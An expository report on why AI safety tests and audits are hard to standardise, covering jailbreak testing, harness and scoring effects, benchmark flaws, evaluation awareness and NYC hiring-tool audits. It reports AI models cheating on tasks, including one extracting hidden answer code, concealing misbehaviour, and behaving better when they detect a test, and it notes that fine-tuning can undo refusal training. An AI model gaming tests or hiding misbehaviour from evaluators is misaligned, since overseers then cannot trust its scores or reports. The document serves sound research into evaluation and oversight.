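Robustness tests for image classifiers depend on a perturbation set, the changes to the input that a robustness claim covers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, why such a set is so hard to define for text. An attack on an image classifier is interesting only if the picture still shows the same thing. If someone replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so researchers limit the size of the change. But a rule that a language model must never give harmful instructions applies to every input. There is no original input from which to measure a change, and any text could be an attack.

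Language models are hard to test mainly because the worst prompts are hard to search for, rather than because there are so many possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has as many as 10^185,000 permitted variants if each value may move by up to 8 levels. These variants all lie close to a known image, though, and the tester can follow the model's gradient towards the worst of them. Gradients are much less useful for searching text, because it consists of separate tokens. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, so the tester's skill matters even more than it does with images.

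Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. People can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas a misclassified image is plainly an error. Evaluators usually leave the decision to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can look better than it is if it resembles the judge. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful answers, and the judge and the developer's output filter both detect the same 90. The filter blocks those 90 and lets through the other 10, which the judge labels harmless, so the laboratory reports that no attack succeeded. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score too, so testers also need to measure usefulness, which is just as hard to define.

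A laboratory can still test ordinary use. If it draws 3,000 prompts at random from a defined population of customer requests and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that population is below about 0.1%. This would be a reasonable standard test for a customer-service chatbot. It would be little help in predicting how often attacks succeed, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

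### One model with several scores

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives some of the results ARC Prize published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

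| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. At the same "high" setting, the gap was 45 points, and Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. OpenAI had seen a similar gain with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that gain to retaining reasoning and condensing conversations.

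Both harnesses are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model works with the features its own developer built for it. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

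Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

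| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks properly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the tester discards those attempts. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts removes evidence, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of its three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model it tested was not far beyond the state of the art on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term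 trend.

ARC-AGI-3 and METR's suite both test capability, so only part of the lesson applies to safety. It applies directly to tests for dangerous capabilities, where a laboratory with a weak harness could report that a model can't do something it can do with better tools. The results don't show how much, or in which direction, a harness changes a model's tendency to refuse, deceive or break rules. Scoring conventions may well matter more in safety tests, because harmfulness has no definite endpoint as a game does, but neither result is evidence of that.

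### Flawed questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time a standard measure of how well models write code. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older set, with three experts reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that were not in the problem description.

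That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem but could not guess the unstated requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would be an increasingly poor measure of programming skill.

Some models did not need to guess, because their training data had included problems or solutions from the test. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model reproduced details of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. The finding is more credible because OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had built and reporting contamination in its own model.

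OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Its AI-assisted review had identified 200 broken tasks, and its panel of engineers had identified 249. A separate audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Nobody can correct the scores by subtracting the bad tasks, partly because some tests are too strict and reject good code, while others check too little and accept bad code.

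Even a sound benchmark stops being useful for comparisons when the best models all score near the top, which is called saturation. For example, Astra's scores on the Provider Adapter harness were too high at every setting to show whether extra reasoning helps. A saturated test can still be useful for certification, just as a brake test is still useful when every new car passes it. But the models must pass because they have the property being tested, not because they have learned the test.

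### Changes between one run and the next

The same model can give different results on the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes and similar bodies, published guidance called *Best Practice* in July 2026. It warns that outputs vary even when the tester sets the model's randomness to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. It also notes that two companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. One may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or accept shorter inputs. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware behind its tests because infrastructure may affect the results.

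Providers also often update closed models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out, so researchers cannot tell which version they are attacking. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all settings. That helps, but an outsider who uses a model over the internet can record only the name the provider gives it. A certificate would need some proof that the model offered under that name had not changed since it was tested.

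Laboratories can deal with random variation by repeating the test, as long as they are clear about what the repetition measures. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all those the laboratory might have asked, the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Running the same 500 questions ten times averages out the variation between runs, but it does not show how the model would do on the questions the laboratory left out. NIST warned in a February 2026 report, AI 800-3, that some ways of calculating benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty. The report analyses the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, using statistical models that separate the sources of variation. Random variation is one of the easier problems to deal with, and a standard could require such an analysis now.

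### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published experiments on covert rule-breaking. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that covert behaviour became more frequent when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less frequent when they added reasoning about being tested. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence that awareness affects the result rather than only being correlated with it.

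This can distort a safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it detects that it is being tested and in 10% when it does not. If it detects half of all tests, the laboratory measures a misbehaviour rate of 5.5%. If a successor has the same two rates but detects 90% of tests, the laboratory measures 1.9%. The successor looks almost three times as safe, although it behaves no differently in real use.

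Testers often look for awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The International Network recommends reporting such remarks but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models frame these thoughts in several ways, with different effects on behaviour, so a single figure for how much awareness a tester has suppressed is unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from eight experiments on 37 open models. One of its questions is whether the models recognise a test or only react to its format. If they only react to format, testers could fix much of the problem by making tests look like ordinary use.

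METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured by having seen these tendencies, and said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them, since those models might have learned to evade detection. This makes it difficult to set an acceptance threshold, because a better score might mean that a model is better at hiding its misbehaviour.

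### Attempts to standardise the tests

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to a certifiable safety test for chatbots, because it has a procedure, a hidden test set and pass marks. The first full version appeared in December 2024. It sends a model prompts, some of them hidden, from twelve categories of hazard and uses other models to judge the answers. Most of its five grades compare the rate of bad answers with that of a reference system built from existing models. A separate jailbreak benchmark, which reached version 0.5 in October 2025, measures how much the safety score falls when the same kinds of request are presented as jailbreaks. The results depend on the judge models, and the jailbreak benchmark covers only the attacks that its designers included. A grade relative to other models shows whether a product is typical for its time, but a typical product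 may not be safe enough.

US government bodies have concentrated on how to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2 in January 2026, a voluntary draft from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Comments closed in March, and the International Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a second draft, open for comment until October 6. It sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, which is close to the opposite of a universal test. NIST also runs a voluntary programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Defense One (2026) describes the programme's aim as a "universal rubric", but the first tasks cover only image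 analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

The international standards follow a similar pattern. ISO's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, appeared in November 2025 as a technical specification. It applies an existing software-testing series to AI and uses each system's risks to select suitable tests. Part 3, ISO's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), was still a draft in 2026 and gives guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Part 7, ISO's *Red teaming*, has been a registered project since April 2025 and gives guidance on deliberate attempts to make a system fail. ISO also lists a part 8, on generative systems that respond to prompts. A laboratory that follows the published part must still choose its own questions and pass mark.

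The International Network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, has also run joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later rounds covered AI agents and more languages. Metrologists also have several laboratories test the same thing to find out whether a method is reproducible, so these exercises may do more for certification than another set of general principles. But the International Network's 2026 guidance deals mainly with automated tests of capability. It excludes red teaming, agents, tests of how a model tends to behave and the interpretation of results, where a safety certificate would most need agreement.

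### The comparison with crash tests

One objection is that other fields also replace outdated tests without concluding that certification is impossible. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, revises its crash tests every few years as manufacturers learn to pass them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States began to test crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers designed for the test by strengthening that side. When the institute later tested the passenger's side, several models with good ratings did much worse, so it added a passenger-side test.

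In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The European Union responded by adding measurements on the road. The AI equivalent would be to check models in actual use, which would address some of the worry about evaluation awareness.

A test doesn't have to stay valid forever, because a certificate can name the edition of the test, as a car's rating names its year. This works for cars because each new crash test measures much the same thing as the last, the forces on a dummy's head, chest and legs, and researchers can compare those forces with injuries in real accidents. Nobody has comparable data linking a chatbot's grade to harm in use, so when one safety benchmark replaces another, it is hard to tell whether the new one measures the same property. AI tests also become outdated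 faster. SWE-Bench Pro went from hard to nearly solved in eight months, which is less time than most standards committees need to agree on a draft.

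## AI audits: criteria, access and the auditor's qualifications

A test score alone is not enough to decide whether a system is acceptable. An auditor has to compare the score with a requirement, check how the developer obtained it and report a conclusion. Auditors can also examine matters that no benchmark covers, such as who in a company may approve a release. In principle, they could make up for some of the weaknesses of the tests, but they lack agreed criteria, they often see only part of the system, and almost anyone may call themselves an AI auditor.

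### Audits and other assessments

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term for evaluations, verifications and audits. An evaluation measures or describes a property, a verification checks whether a particular claim is true, and an audit compares findings with stated criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that an audit is systematic, independent and based on evidence.

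Suppose a bank allows its chatbot to give investment advice in at most 1% of conversations. An evaluator samples 1,000 conversations and finds advice in 3% of them. A red team looks for prompts that make the chatbot give advice, and may find one that always works, but this would not measure how often ordinary customers receive advice. An inspector checks whether the filter against advice is switched on in the running system. An auditor checks the sample and the filter, compares the 3% with the 1% limit, and reports that the chatbot does not comply. Assurance is the confidence that readers can place in that report. Many published "AI audits" are evaluations because they have no such limit to compare their results with.

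The choice of criteria can determine an audit's result. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and reported racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

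Both statements can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 reoffend. A flag is right 80% of the time in both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 20% of the people in the first group who do not reoffend (10 of 50) and 5% of those in the second (4 of 80). It would pass an audit that requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups but fail one that requires equal rates of wrongful flags.

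Auditors also differ in their relation to the developer. An internal auditor works for the developer and can correct faults before release, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the results and tend not to trust them. A contracted auditor is an outsider working on agreed terms. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who share non-public information usually do so under individual contracts, and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An independent auditor has no stake in the outcome and decides what to examine and report, but often has the least access. ProPublica, for example, worked from public records and never saw how COMPAS calculated its scores.

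Finally, an audit may examine an organisation's decisions, a model's behaviour or a finished application in its setting. A good result for one can mislead people about another, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a company may control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal version with wider permissions. It may also loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit without changing the model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harmful work in small steps as part of a larger program. A secure public interface also does little good if thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole. This makes certification harder, because a certificate requires a fixed object of assessment and a company changes even more often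 than its models do.

### The comparison with financial audit

Proposals for AI audits often use financial auditing as a model. Accounting standards specify, for instance, when a sale counts as revenue, and separate auditing standards specify how an auditor should check the accounts. Auditors need a licence. In the United States, firms that audit listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects them and can punish them. Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

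| Function | Financial audit in the US | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for what is audited | Accounting standards | A law, the developer's own policies, or criteria chosen for the occasion |
| Rules for conducting the audit | Auditing standards | Mostly private contracts |
| Entry to the profession | Licence | No general licence |
| Oversight of auditors | PCAOB | No equivalent |

The most serious gap in AI auditing is probably the lack of anything like accounting standards. Without them, even a licensed and supervised auditor would have to decide what "adequate safeguards" means. If the criteria come from the developer's own policy, a vague policy makes the audit easier to pass than a strict one does.

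Laws don't provide consistent audit criteria either. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that different documents cover and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both apply to developers of the most capable models, only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour. Both laws leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour and partly covers the social harms. Two auditors examining the same company, one under the California law and the other under the EU code, could therefore look for different risks.

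Financial audits sometimes fail to catch fraud, as they did at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. Such a gap seems even more likely for AI, since few readers of an audit report could tell what the auditor had left out.

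### New York City's bias audits

The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from hiring. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

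The law requires auditors to calculate a defined quantity, the impact ratio, whereas most AI audits have no defined quantity to measure. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If an employer selects 40% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

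Where a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This can hide differences between groups among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, and the ratio is 0.25.

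In a small group, one person's score can change other groups' impact ratios. In one of the worked examples in the City of New York's rules, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic men (12 of 16) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (3 of 4) tie for the highest rate of scoring above the median, at 75%. If the fourth man in the smaller group had also scored above an unchanged median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their scores. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%. The DCWP has not specified when a result is statistically significant.

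Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look, but the law does not adopt it. According to the DCWP's FAQ, the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144.

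### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In an invented example, two employers each receive 100 applications from each of two groups.

| | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

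Employer A selects group 1 at twice the rate of group 2, and employer B favours group 2 even more strongly. The two disparities cancel out in the pooled data, where both groups have the same selection rate.

New York City's rules allow both employers to rely on the pooled audit. An employer may do so if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool before. In one example in the rules, an employer may use the pooled audit even though it has three years of data, enough for a statistically significant audit of its own. The employers don't need to have used the tool for the same kind of job. Employers A and B could therefore both publish a ratio of 1.

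Allowing pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants from some groups for its own ratios to mean much. But the rules could still require every employer with enough data to publish its own ratios next to the pooled ones. Even if the pooled figure describes the tool's average effect across its customers fairly well, the effect on applicants to any one employer may differ from that average.

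Employers with too little historical data may also use test data, and the DCWP requires only an explanation of where that data came from. Auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, for example from a name, so an employer that never asked for this information may have to use test data or other employers' results.

### What happened when the law took effect

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The rules cover a tool's output only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. So two employers can use the same tool with the same settings but have different duties.

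Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the effect in October and November 2023. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After the researchers checked the students' findings and added results from a survey of employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University or offered many internships, so the results may not hold for other parts of the labour market.

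Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining employers, about 95% of the sample, broke the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call null compliance. If no report was found, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

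Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the study began. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues caution that their data are consistent with employers withholding bad results for this reason but do not prove it.

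Later research found more audits, but still few. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and obtained 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then examined how the DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, whereas the department had found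 one. These violations were only potential because employers' freedom to interpret the law also limits what a state auditor can establish. Checking whether an employer has published the right documents should be much easier than judging a model, yet the two sets of reviewers reached very different results.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Any scheme that depends on complaints has this weakness, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

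### What an auditor can conclude from each kind of access

An auditor in New York can calculate impact ratios from records of past decisions without running the tool. The ratios may reveal a disparity but not its cause. Audits of other risks need more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors can do with each kind of access.

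| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs | Proof that particular failures exist, and failure rates for a chosen set of inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | A more efficient search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, tests for hidden abilities, and evidence about causes |
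| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Evidence about where a fault came from and what the developer knew |

When auditors have only black-box access, finding a failure is stronger evidence than searching and finding none, as in robustness tests. Auditors can learn more if they can also train the model further. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples largely undid that training. An auditor who can train the model in this way learns what it could do if someone stole it or removed its safeguards.

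White-box access might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had identified as conservative or liberal, the model probably could not adapt its answers in this way. The reasoning is sound, but a capable model given the statement "I am a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, if only to follow the conversation. The auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses it to adapt its answers. Casper and colleagues also mentioned sparse autoencoders as a promising tool for such work, but they were writing before the negative results of 2025 and 2026.

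A 2025 experiment by Anthropic provides some direct evidence that access matters. Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model did not. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, so it doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed.

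*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access. This access provides evidence about how the actual system behaves, and auditors can use it on any kind of model without knowing how the model works. That generality matters for a universal standard because methods that need gradients or activations don't suit every kind of model. However, an audit method that works for every system will tend to examine each one less deeply.

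A single label can also cover different combinations of access. Casper and colleagues count access to output probabilities as grey-box and note that grey-box access comes in many degrees. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose combines black-box queries with access to the model's chain of thought and to the scores from which output probabilities are calculated. A reader who sees "grey-box audit" in a report would have to check what access the auditor had.

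### Developers' reasons for refusing access

Security is the strongest reason for a developer to refuse an auditor access. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every additional person with access adds risk. Trade secrets are another concern, especially if one auditor works for several competitors. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law may prevent a developer from sharing some training data, and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see.

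Casper and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. An auditor could send tests to the developer's servers and receive the results without being able to copy the model. Or the auditor could work on the developer's premises, as more than 300 inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional penalties already protect the secrets companies share with financial auditors. Some of the technical methods are still immature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware so that neither the developer nor the evaluator had to reveal its secrets to the other. The trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

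Liability is a harder problem, because secure rooms and confidentiality agreements don't change what the auditor finds. A company that learns of a danger and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one that never looked, and the New York results suggest that employers understand this. One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some legal claims if it submits to an audit. But if the protection is too broad, people harmed by the product lose a way to get compensation. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, on condition that the auditors follow established good practice, which AI auditing does not yet have.

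### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how thorough an audit of a leading developer was. The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

An AAL-1 audit, which gives limited assurance, usually takes a few weeks and concentrates on one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, reads its chain of thought, can switch off filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and sees some internal documents, but takes most of the company's statements on trust. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. It can't find undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment or abilities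 that only skilled testers can bring out. The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers receive. That check would provide the proof of identity that a certificate for a closed model needs. An audit at this level should detect carelessness and selective reporting of good results. Its findings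 still depend on the samples being representative and the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

At AAL-3 (high assurance), the auditor stays for several years, has white-box access to every model and may examine any decision or process. Automated systems continuously monitor the company's models and computing power. Together, these measures should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They would not reveal very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself.

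AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident records and destroy hardware samples to look for hidden modifications. Brundage and colleagues base this level partly on how arms-control treaties are verified, and suggest that it could one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China.

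| Level | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more demand for audits, but they are also among those who know best what current audits miss.

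The levels would improve on reports that don't explain what the auditor saw. Their main weakness is that they specify what goes into an audit, such as time, documents and access, but include no measurements of what share of faults auditors find at each level. Two teams could both claim AAL-2 after doing very different work. Researchers could measure detection rates by planting known faults in a model and a set of company records, then having several teams audit them at each level. If AAL-2 teams found 80% of the faults and AAL-1 teams found 30%, the labels would give buyers and insurers useful information.

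The levels also do not specify the audit criteria. Auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. An auditor could therefore reach AAL-3 when assessing whether a company follows a weak policy.

### Who may audit, and who pays

Verma and colleagues emphasise that an auditor depends on what the developer has prepared. They define auditability as the features of a system and its organisation that make an audit possible, such as logs and traceable data. A system can be auditable without being explainable, because an auditor may be able to check its records and results without understanding the model's reasoning. But developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, particularly for training and test data. Even a qualified auditor who arrives after release can't recreate records that nobody kept.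 A qualified auditor would also face the other obstacles that Verma and colleagues report: a lack of standard tools and metrics, and a lack of specific guidance in the AI Act on how to achieve explainability for an audit.

New York's law defines auditors' independence but barely addresses their competence. It disqualifies auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and its rules require no examination or licence. This may be acceptable for a calculation as simple as the impact ratio, although someone still has to judge whether the data are good enough. An audit of a general-purpose model can require knowledge of machine learning, computer security, biology and corporate governance, so having no such requirements would be unacceptable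 there. The standard ISO/IEC 42006 addresses bodies that certify AI management systems, which is different from testing a model.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate qualifications for different specialities, and an oversight body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their requirements for independence rise with the level of assurance. At AAL-1, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, people must wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and audit firms may not depend too much on one source of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

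Auditors may find it hard to meet the limit on income from a single client. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when one client of public interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. Few companies develop the most capable models, so a specialist audit firm might have few clients. If it had five that paid equal fees, each would provide 20% of the total, above the 15% threshold. The firm could take on other work, or an industry fund or a government could pay it, but whoever controls the fund could then influence the auditor.

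Two California bills, in their 2025 forms, proposed different ways to regulate auditors. AB 1405 would have created a public register. Anyone who wanted to carry out an AI audit required by state law would have had to enrol with a state agency, and the public could have reported misconduct. The law requiring the audit would have set the criteria. SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would have submitted its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, so two of them could have certified similar models against different criteria. A developer could then have chosen the more lenient organisation, unless the Attorney General was able to compare the plans and reject the weaker one.

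## What can be certified today

SB 813 was only a proposal, but certifiers already issue AI-related certificates. Most cover a company's procedures. A few cover products, and nearly all of those apply to one fixed use.

### Certificates for organisations

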